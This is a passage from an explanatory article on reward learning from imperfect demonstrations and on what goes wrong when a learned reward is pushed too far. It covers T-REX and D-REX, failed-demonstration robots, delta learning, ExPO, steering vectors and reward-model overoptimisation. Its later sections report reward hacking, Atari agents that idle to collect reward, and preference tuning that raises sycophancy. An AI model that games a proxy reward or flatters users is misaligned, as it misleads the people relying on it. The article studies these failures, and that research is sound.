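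Brown and colleagues trained the robots on the reward learned from the rankings, plus a standard penalty for using large forces at the joints, which discourages violent movement. A robot trained on the penalty alone did not learn to move forward, so the learned reward was necessary. But the penalty also supplied a limit that the robots did not have to infer from the ranking.

A precise ranking was less important. The Hopper results held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. Ranking the recordings by when the AI player made them, on the assumption that later attempts were better, gave similar results in most stages.

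### D-REX makes its own ranking

T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings, but its successor, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), starts from unranked demonstrations of roughly similar quality. It trains a policy to copy them, then worsens the copy by making it act at random some of the time. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 per cent random actions, and recorded 20 games at each. D-REX ranks recordings with less noise above those with more and passes the ranking to T-REX.

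The ranked examples in D-REX run from random play up to about the demonstrator's level, and the method extrapolates on the assumption that whatever changed along the way should keep changing in the same direction. It is as if the soup program had taken one decent soup, watered it down to make worse ones, and inferred that the cook wanted something even less watery.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. On the two simulated robots, its reward was 77 per cent higher in Hopper and 418 per cent higher in HalfCheetah. The nine tasks did not include Hero. For the seven Atari games, the researchers also trained a player without the demonstrations, giving it one point for every time step it survived.

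| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

An agent rewarded only for staying alive beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and scored about three-quarters as much as D-REX in each. Much of the gain in those games therefore required no information about what the demonstrator was trying to do. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX. A player can survive indefinitely in both by doing nothing, so the agent rewarded for survival learned almost nothing about scoring, while D-REX beat the demonstrations.

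Some players trained with D-REX sat at the start screen and collected a small reward for every frame. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings in which the player did nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

The method also depends on performance getting steadily worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues found that this was nearly true in their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may not hold in more complex domains. It adds that both T-REX and D-REX train a policy on a fixed reward, which can cause trouble when the policy reaches states absent from the demonstrations.

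### How common is it now?

Researchers still build on these methods, though not always to go beyond the examples. *TROFI* (2025) uses T-REX's training formula to assign rewards to a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names D-REX as work with closely related aims. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of studying the whole set of rewards that could explain a demonstrator with a stated degree of imperfection. Comparisons can shrink that set without reducing it to a single reward.

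Some recent methods treat the demonstrations as an upper limit. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, an algorithm that learns from ranked good and bad demonstrations and ranks every good one above anything the learner ever does. That is sensible when the demonstrations come from an expert, as they did in the experiments, but if the learner outdid them, LEOPARD would train its reward model to score the demonstrations above the better behaviour. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on a series of policies that improve until they match an expert, whom the method assumes to be optimal. If the expert is not optimal, a reward model could pass this test and still be wrong about policies better than the expert.

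*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear success on a physical robot. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick can move it along only some of its axes at a time and has to keep switching between them. The person knows where the arm should go but gets it there slowly. In a task of picking up and placing an object, a robot that imitated the person took 100 seconds, and one trained with the paper's method took 12.

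The new method gives each state a proximity value that depends on how many steps remain before the goal:

proximity = δ^(steps remaining), with δ between 0 and 1

If δ is 0.95, a state ten steps from the goal has a proximity of 0.60, and the goal has a proximity of 1. The reward for a movement is the increase in proximity, so the rewards on the way to the goal can't add up to more than 1, and the robot gains nothing by going past it. The robot can gain by arriving sooner, because later rewards count for slightly less.

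The robot also has to assign values to states that the person never visited. If one of the robot's own attempts passes through such a state between two states with reliable values, the method gives it a value between theirs. Otherwise, the method trains the value towards zero. Li and colleagues therefore rely on interpolation, whereas T-REX relies on extrapolation. Their robot was faster than the person, but the demonstrations had already shown it the goal.

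Researchers now commonly aim to beat the demonstrator, but they have succeeded on a fairly narrow set of tasks, namely arcade games, simulated running, and navigation or manipulation with a definite goal. These results don't show that a robot can routinely learn from poor examples of any task and outperform them.

### Was there simply a lot of room to improve?

One explanation for the successes is that the tasks reward a quantity that can keep growing, such as points or distance, and the examples scored far below what was achievable, so more was still better at every level the learner reached.

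The running robots fit this explanation fairly well. In the first stage, when the examples were worst, the HalfCheetah and Hopper trained with T-REX both went about four times as far as the best example. In the later stages they went between 1.4 and 2 times as far. The third-stage Hopper came within 1 per cent of the ceiling, and the true reward never penalised it for going too far.

The Atari examples were also very poor. According to Brown and colleagues, the demonstrations in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues were 38 times better on average. In Seaquest, T-REX beat its best example by scoring 747, but the best demonstration in the 2018 study scored 101,120. The method in that study surpassed its demonstrations in only three of nine games. The two methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the theoretical condition that a bad demonstrator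 is easier to beat.

However, some learners with room to improve still failed to outdo their examples. Hero also awards points, and the best demonstration in the other study scored 99,320, so there was plenty of room above 13,235. The second-stage Ant had examples at 30 per cent of the ceiling and did far worse than the best of them. The learned reward also has to keep rising with performance as the learner improves. Removing one more brick or alien is progress at any level of skill, but surviving for longer in Pong is not always progress.

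None of the main successes tests what happens when too much of the valued quantity is harmful. The Hopper task, for example, did not require the robot to keep to a comfortable speed.

### Targets that a robot can overshoot

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, studied two tasks in which too much is as bad as too little. In the first, a robot had to flip a foam block onto its end. The robot could not lift the block all the way, so it had to give it a push. The block fell back if the push was too weak and toppled over the other side if it was too strong. In the second, the robot used a small catapult to launch a ball into a basket on a wall.

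Suppose the block needs a push of 10 units, and a person tries 4, 6 and 8. The block gets closer to upright each time, so stronger pushes rank higher. A learner that tries 10 will succeed, but one that keeps going to 14 will knock the block over. A failed attempt at 13 would be more useful than another at 7, because it would show that the right push is between 8 and 13.

Grollman and Billard scored the robot's attempts with rewards that decrease on either side of the target. The reward was higher the closer the block came to upright before falling back or, if it went over, the slower it was moving as it passed upright. For the basket, the reward was exp(−|y|), where y is how far above or below the rim the ball hit the wall.

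The Donut method starts from failed demonstrations. The robot behaves much as the person did where the failures agree. Where they differ, it tries movements away from their average, on the assumption that the person was unsure about that part. The name comes from the shape of the probability distribution, which has a hole in the middle where the failed movements are. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, the original version, in *Donut as I do* (2011), requires someone to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. That sorting shows the learner which way to go from each example, which a ranking from worst to best does not.

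*Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) reports that a robot needed an average of 4.2 attempts to stand a block up and 6.7 to hit a basket, while people needed 5.2 and 3.5. The robot started each time from two failed demonstrations and received no reward for its own attempts. It outdid these examples by searching around them rather than by assuming that more force was better.

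These tasks each involved a single joint, and the approach worked less well when the robot had to choose several settings at once. In simulations of such tasks, the best overall strategy was to search near the person's last attempt. In one difficult task with a single correct answer, that strategy took from 45 to 64,756 trials, depending on whose attempts the robot started from. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) reports more success with table tennis, where a robot learned faster from failed human attempts than from a random strategy. For harder tasks, Grollman and Billard suggest having a person watch the robot's new attempts and grade each one as "better", "worse" or "no change", so that the robot can detect when it has started to go too far.

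## What happens when a language model is pushed further in the preferred direction?

Language models can also outdo the ranked examples they are trained on. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved a model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it on pairs of answers from models no better than itself. With DPO, they also produced a model that turned nearly every word it wrote into a heading.

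### Three headings rather than two

The headings came from a small experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. Its answers to a set of test prompts contained 5.9 bold headings on average. Geng and colleagues tuned it on pairs in which the better answer had three headings and the worse one had two. After tuning, it wrote 81.1 headings per answer, although a model that copied the better answers would have written fewer than before.

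| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Prefer three headings to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer two headings to three | 1.1 |
| Prefer one three-heading answer to another | 6.1 |
| Imitate three-heading answers | 4.4 |
| Imitate nine-heading answers | 24.6 |

Training on reversed pairs nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the increase came from the one-heading difference and not from DPO in general. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the number of headings towards three. But imitation can also overshoot, as the model trained to imitate nine-heading answers wrote almost 25.

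The pairs contain no information about answers with four or forty headings, but a network that becomes more likely to add a third heading may also become more likely to add a thirtieth. A slight preference can then have a very large effect far from the examples. Suppose training makes an answer with three headings 10 per cent more likely relative to one with two, and the same factor applies to each additional heading. An answer with 80 headings then becomes about 1,500 times more likely, relative to one with three, than it was before training.

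Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of headings to test whether a model could go beyond its examples. By that definition, 81 headings is a success. A reader who prefers three headings to two because they make a short answer easier to scan would call it a failure, even though that reader would rank the training pairs in the same order as someone counting headings.

### Gains on general benchmarks

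In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had two smaller models from the same family answer each prompt and always labelled the larger one's answer as better, without anyone reading either. In their best dataset, the labels matched OpenAI's GPT-4o's judgments on 80.5 per cent of pairs. Before this tuning, Tülu averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

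| Preferred and rejected answers | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |

Tülu's developers had reached a score of 63.0 using answers from much larger models, with GPT-4o choosing the better ones, and the pairs from smaller models did equally well.

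Some of the gain came from learning from a stronger model. On a test of competition mathematics, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 after tuning doesn't show that it went beyond its examples. But on seven of the eleven benchmarks, the tuned model beat both Qwen 3B and its own earlier score. The Llama pairs give clearer evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3B scored 75.7 and Tülu 76.0, and Tülu scored 81.5 after tuning. The averages also depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. That benchmark contributed about a third of the total gain from the Qwen 3B pairs.

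Geng and colleagues ran a stricter test and found a much smaller effect. They trained Llama 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3B, so none of the preferred answers were better than what the model could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it instead to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

Going further helped here but not with headings, partly because a solution to a mathematics problem can't be too correct. A benchmark that counts right answers also might not detect other excesses that came with the improvement, such as solutions that are too long.

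The researchers next varied the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers by building 21 datasets from seven sizes of Qwen model. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu improved more as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. Two datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, and the rejected answers came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Even those rejected answers were probably much better than Tülu's own.

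Other developers have used the method to train an open reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) paired answers that no longer helped when the model imitated them with even worse ones, then tuned the model on these pairs with DPO. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) confirms that pairs from weak models can improve stronger reasoning models. But the gains are not always large. In five comparisons in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from two models changed the average benchmark result by between −0.14 and +0.82 per cent. In one of these comparisons, drawing the answers from a wider set of models raised the gain from 0.55 to 1.45 per cent, which suggests that the quirks of a single pair of models can limit the gain.

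### How two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a simplified problem in which a model sorts points into two classes. The correct boundary between the classes is flat, and each model is a direction perpendicular to its own boundary. A model's error rate depends only on the angle between its direction and the ideal one. For example, a model 36 degrees from the ideal classifies 80 per cent of points correctly.

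A student then learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher to those of a worse one. On average, each training step moves the student's direction by a small multiple of

better teacher's direction − worse teacher's direction

The better teacher's direction has more of the ideal in it, so subtracting the worse teacher's leaves something that points at least partly towards the ideal. This is true even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. The first steps help the student if

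(a_better − a_worse) × (1 − a_student²) > a_student × overlap

where each a is the cosine of that model's angle from the ideal, so a higher a means a more accurate model. The overlap measures how strongly the teachers' mistakes push the student further into its own. When the models have many dimensions, unrelated mistakes hardly overlap, and the condition usually holds. If the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

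The student may not improve much if all three models make unrelated mistakes. In this example, it then peaks at 80.2 per cent. Moving it about twice as far cancels the gain, and if training never stops, it falls to 57 per cent, below both teachers. The student does much better if the worse teacher makes the same mistakes as the better one, only more strongly, because most of the mistakes then cancel in the subtraction. It peaks at 87 per cent and settles at 85 if training never stops. Two sizes of the same language model may be more like this second case, though the theorem does not cover language models.

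The proof also assumes that the goal is a direction. Under this assumption, a model that points in exactly the right direction gets every answer right, and moving further in that direction does no harm. The proof therefore explains how comparing poor answers can show which direction to move in, but it doesn't cover a feature like headings, where the reader wants a particular amount.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

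In the two datasets that made Tülu worse, DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour. Both probabilities can fall because DPO trains the model to increase the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer 10 per cent of the time and the rejected one 5 per cent. If training changes these to 8 and 2 per cent, the ratio rises from 2:1 to 4:1, but the model gives the preferred answer less often. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody compared with either of these two.

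Bareilles and colleagues tracked the scores of preferred and rejected answers while tuning six Llama models. Each kind of answer sometimes gained and sometimes lost. The reason is easiest to see in a single training step on a single pair. Let g be the change to the model's parameters that raises the preferred answer's score fastest, and h the same for the rejected answer. The step moves the parameters along g − h, so that

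- the preferred answer's score changes in proportion to g · (g − h)
- its lead over the rejected answer changes in proportion to (g − h) · (g − h)

The lead can't shrink, because a squared quantity is never negative, but the preferred answer's score can fall if the two answers have a lot in common. In the earlier example, a user prefers a soup with one unit of salt to a soup with two, so g is 1 and h is 2. The preferred soup's score changes by 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, while its lead grows.

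Bareilles and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a model that has finished training. If one more comparison in favour of an answer is added with a very small weight, and the model moves to a nearby optimum, that answer's lead over its rival will not fall. The result covers DPO under mild conditions, but only for small changes.

Guaranteeing that the preferred answer's own score rises would require much more. Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is roughly that evidence about any answer must affect that answer at least as much as it affects any other. This has to hold across every possible answer to a prompt, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. They consider the condition highly unlikely to hold for language models.

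Fageot and colleagues prove that some simpler learners that generalise never lower an answer's score after it wins a comparison. In one example, a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and an adjustment for the video itself. A win raises the video's score and, by a smaller amount, the scores of other videos on the same channel. The proof applies when items are sorted into categories, but it doesn't apply to the soup example, because one soup has twice as much salt as the other.

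Even such a guarantee wouldn't have prevented the 81 headings, because it would only stop a three-heading answer from losing points for beating a two-heading answer. An answer with 80 headings could still gain far more.

### Extending the change that training made

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolated more literally. Their method, ExPO, takes a model's parameters before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and continues along the line between them:

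θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

With α at 0.3, the new model lies 30 per cent further along than training took it. No more training is necessary. If Ω(θ) stands for how well a model with parameters θ satisfies human preferences, then for a small step

Ω(θ₂) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α × (slope of Ω at θ₁) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The step helps if quality is still rising in that direction when training stops. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely, partly because the KL penalty limits how far models move during training. The approximation ignores curvature, so it supports only a small step.

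The researchers tried five values of α, from 0.1 to 0.5, and kept whichever one a separate reward model scored highest. The method therefore supplied the direction, and the reward model's scores determined how far to go. All twelve open models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to baseline answers from GPT-4. The average gain was 4.4 percentage points, or 2.1 after correcting for the judge's bias towards long answers, so about half of the apparent improvement may have come from length.

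Zheng and colleagues examined this more closely by training models on different amounts of data. In the full dataset, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) and the rejected ones 277. The model trained on 40 per cent of the data started writing far longer answers at very small values of α, without a lasting gain in the reward model's score. The best scores usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens. They concluded that ExPO amplifies whatever a model has learned in training, including a bias towards length. A model trained on 20 per cent of the data improved more from ExPO than one trained on all of it, and ended up slightly better.

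ExPO failed when the second model was not a preference-trained version of the first. For example, extrapolating from one release of a chat model to a later, better release that developers had trained separately did not help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality may peak between two such models and already be falling at the second. Similarly, a cook who likes 0.6 per cent salt best might prefer a soup with 0.7 per cent to one with 0.2 per cent, but adding more salt would make it worse.

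*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the change that preference training makes in a small model to train a larger one. The method divides the small model's probability for an answer after preference training by its probability before, raises that ratio to a power, and trains the large model to change its own probability for the answer by the resulting factor. In one experiment the power was 10, so an answer that became 1.2 times as likely in the small model should become about six times as likely in the large one, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1.

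This kind of amplification can stay within limits. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the small model for writing summaries of 20 to 30 tokens and penalised anything shorter or longer. The large model learned to stay in that range about as reliably as one trained directly on the reward. The small model had learned that summaries could be too long, whereas the pairs in the headings experiment contained no answer with too many headings.

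### Turning up one trait

Steering lets researchers strengthen a trait gradually and measure the effects. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for prompts that bring out a trait, then subtract the average for prompts that bring out its opposite. The result is called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model runs tends to strengthen the trait, and researchers can add more of it by multiplying it by a larger number.

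Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as talking like a pirate, deceiving the user or imitating Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers. For most behaviours, the trait became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily throughout, nearly to zero at the highest strengths. The trait probably faded because incoherent text can't express much of a personality.

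A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, kept improving with stronger steering. A habit such as double spacing may persist in text that no longer makes sense. The paper is less clear about which other traits are easiest to strengthen. One passage reports that personality traits peak low and fade early, while another gives them an average of 90.8 out of 100, compared with 67.1 for characters such as pirates.

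Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested five traits in a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which worked through 50 tasks with tools such as web search. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were requests for help from the user. Strengthening the autonomy vector again increased independent actions only up to a point. They rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per task at strength 2 and by about as much at strength 3, but above strength 5 the model stopped using tools altogether.

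The effect of the vector for eagerness to use tools changed direction as its strength increased. At strength 2, the share of tasks in which the model used no tool rose from 38 to 58 per cent. At strength 3, the model made 4.26 tool calls per task, compared with 1.34 before steering, and 88 per cent of them were web searches. Someone who stopped at strength 2 would have concluded that the vector reduced tool use. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking did not help at any strength. They made the model ask for help less often but did not make it do anything else instead.

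The vectors' names did not always match their effects. Yap found that all five mainly changed how readily the model acted on its own. Even the deference vector, at its most effective setting, made the model ask the user less and take more initiative. The vectors for risk-taking and tool use came from signals that identified their traits almost equally well, but only the tool-use vector could increase its trait. A direction can therefore reliably separate examples without causing the difference between them.

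Steering a model towards accuracy can also go too far. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) steered models towards activations associated with confidence, because confident answers are more often right. On two sets of questions, a small Llama model's accuracy rose with the steering strength but began to fall at 0.5, the highest strength in that test. The best strength ranged from 0.03 to 0.9 across models and sets of questions. Liu and colleagues note that the method can reinforce a mistake if the model is already confident about it.

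All three studies measured traits, coherence or accuracy. Unlike a separate trial with a steered model, none asked people which dose they liked best. A trait score peaks at the dose where the method produces the most of that trait, but people may prefer a much lower dose.

### What tuning on people's choices amplifies

Ordinary preference tuning also strengthens several traits at once, including some that nobody chose to strengthen. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people in many countries had given to language models in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also adapted to each individual. Two years after the ratings were collected, 530 of the original raters talked with both versions, the untuned model, and a model whose instructions described the user, without knowing which was which.

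People preferred the tuned versions. On a 100-point scale, they rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the untuned model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. The tuned models also behaved differently. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on scales from 1 to 10, and the tuned models scored higher on three traits:

| Trait | Increase with tuning | Higher rating per extra point of the trait |
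|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | 0.63 | 1.1 |

The right-hand column comes from a statistical model that controls for the other traits and length. Multiplying across each row gives a rough idea of what people were responding to. The extra specificity would correspond to about 2.2 points on the rating scale, the extra sycophancy to 1.1 and the extra relationship-seeking to 0.7. These are correlations, so the traits may not have caused the higher ratings. The trait increases also combine the two tuned versions, so they don't separate out what personalisation added.

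The tuned models also wrote longer first answers, averaging 355 characters compared with 306 for the untuned model, even though the answers people had rated in 2023 came from models told to stay under 50 words. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied by 1.57 the odds that people would choose it.

These users still tended to give higher ratings when the model showed somewhat more of each trait, in conversations that could be as short as a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which a single session can't measure. The increases in the traits were also small, about half a point on a ten-point scale, so the ratings don't show how people would react to a model that flattered them several points more.

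## Why does quality fall when a learned reward is optimised too hard?

People gave slightly higher ratings to models that flattered them slightly more, but changes that small can't show what happens if training goes much further in the same direction. To find out, researchers train a policy to raise the learned score, called the proxy, and track a separate reference score that training does not use and that stands in for what people want. The reference score often rises at first and then levels off or falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

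### A large model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one the judge scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The smaller model's score was the proxy, and the judge's score was the reference.

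They raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays as it is and writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the policy itself, here without a KL penalty in most runs. For both methods, Gao and colleagues recorded how far behaviour had moved from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from n alone:

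KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple curves fitted the reference score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each reward model's results, and this β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. The gain rises quickly at first if α is large and soon fades if β is large.

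The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

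Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality fell more gently with larger reward models and with more comparisons, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

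Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Smaller models extrapolated answer length more strongly, and correcting for length did not prevent the fall in quality.

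### How much improvement can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from two limits. Suppose the true scores of all possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy that stays within the budget K can raise the average true score by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about the scores.

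The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The learner has no information about the rest, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, it finds the top answer among the 2pM, which is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The lower of the two limits applies.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. Their reference judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers. They then recorded the highest average reference score that each proxy reached. The table shows how well different curves fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

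| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The gains clearly slow a great deal as data accumulate, but the choice between the top two rows is less certain. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies but could not separate the two curves for the smallest. With added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

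The practical rule is to set the budget K in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If a developer goes from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million, the logarithm doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, so the budget can double, but the attainable gain rises by only 41 per cent. The value of p is hard to know because it describes how far comparisons made for one prompt apply to another. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing an initial one.

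Under this formula, quality levels off but never falls. In the proof, each answer's proxy score is its expected true score given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets the average score. A policy gains nothing by moving towards such answers, and optimising harder never lowers the expected true score. A shortage of data therefore explains why improvement stops. For quality to fall, the reward model must also give high scores to bad answers, which a neural network can easily do when it extrapolates.

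### Selecting the answers that the proxy overrates

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. In the same way, the answer with the highest proxy score is likely to be overrated.

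But overrating alone doesn't make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average and overrated by 2. One that scores 6 points above average is 3 points better and overrated by 3. The overrating grows, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues prove that with errors of this kind, the reference score must keep rising with the proxy score, and they conclude that something else was happening in their experiment.

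For quality to fall, higher scores must go with lower quality among the top answers. Khalaf and colleagues simulated this with 60,000 answers and a proxy that matched the true reward except among the highest scorers, which it ranked in reverse order. If the faulty region is the top 5 per cent, a single answer has a 5 per cent chance of coming from it. The highest-scoring of 14 answers has a 51 per cent chance, and the highest-scoring of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. The reward model is the same throughout and would be 95 per cent reliable in a check on typical answers, but harder selection draws more often from the region where it fails.

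Faults of this kind are likely to be most common where training data are thin, because nothing there corrects the reward model's scores. According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards answers unlike the training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers. It keeps giving higher scores to longer answers, even beyond the length at which they stop being better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expect such failures to account for most of the fall in their curves, though they did not measure the share.

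Optimisation can also lower quality without moving far from the data. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy can be badly wrong about answers the starting model already gives. Optimisation can then do damage by making those answers more common.

### When the curve does not turn down

An inaccurate proxy can still be safe to optimise. Wahi's simplest example is a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This makes every score wrong but keeps the answers in the right order, so the highest-scoring answer is always the best one.

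Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves for true quality under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Which one applies depends on how true quality changes across the starting model's answers when they are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score. If quality never falls along this ranking, more selection never hurts. If it rises along most of the ranking but drops towards the top, strong enough selection lowers quality. They state that the curve can change direction only once, whatever the true reward, which seems too strong. If the good answers were split between the middle of the ranking and the very top, the curve could rise, fall and rise again. The result does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking.

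The size of the largest errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true utility plus an error. If the error is independent of utility, and extreme values of both are rare enough ("light-tailed"), then loosening the KL penalty lets true utility grow without limit, provided utility has no upper bound. If enormous errors are less rare ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can reach a huge average score by occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer. This hardly changes its overall behaviour, so the KL penalty stays small, and average utility can end up no better than at the start.

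Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found results mostly consistent with light ones. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it in 1 per cent of its answers would reach a KL divergence of about 13 and barely raise its average score. These results are moderately reassuring, but the theorem that guarantees rising utility also assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this assumption.

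### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

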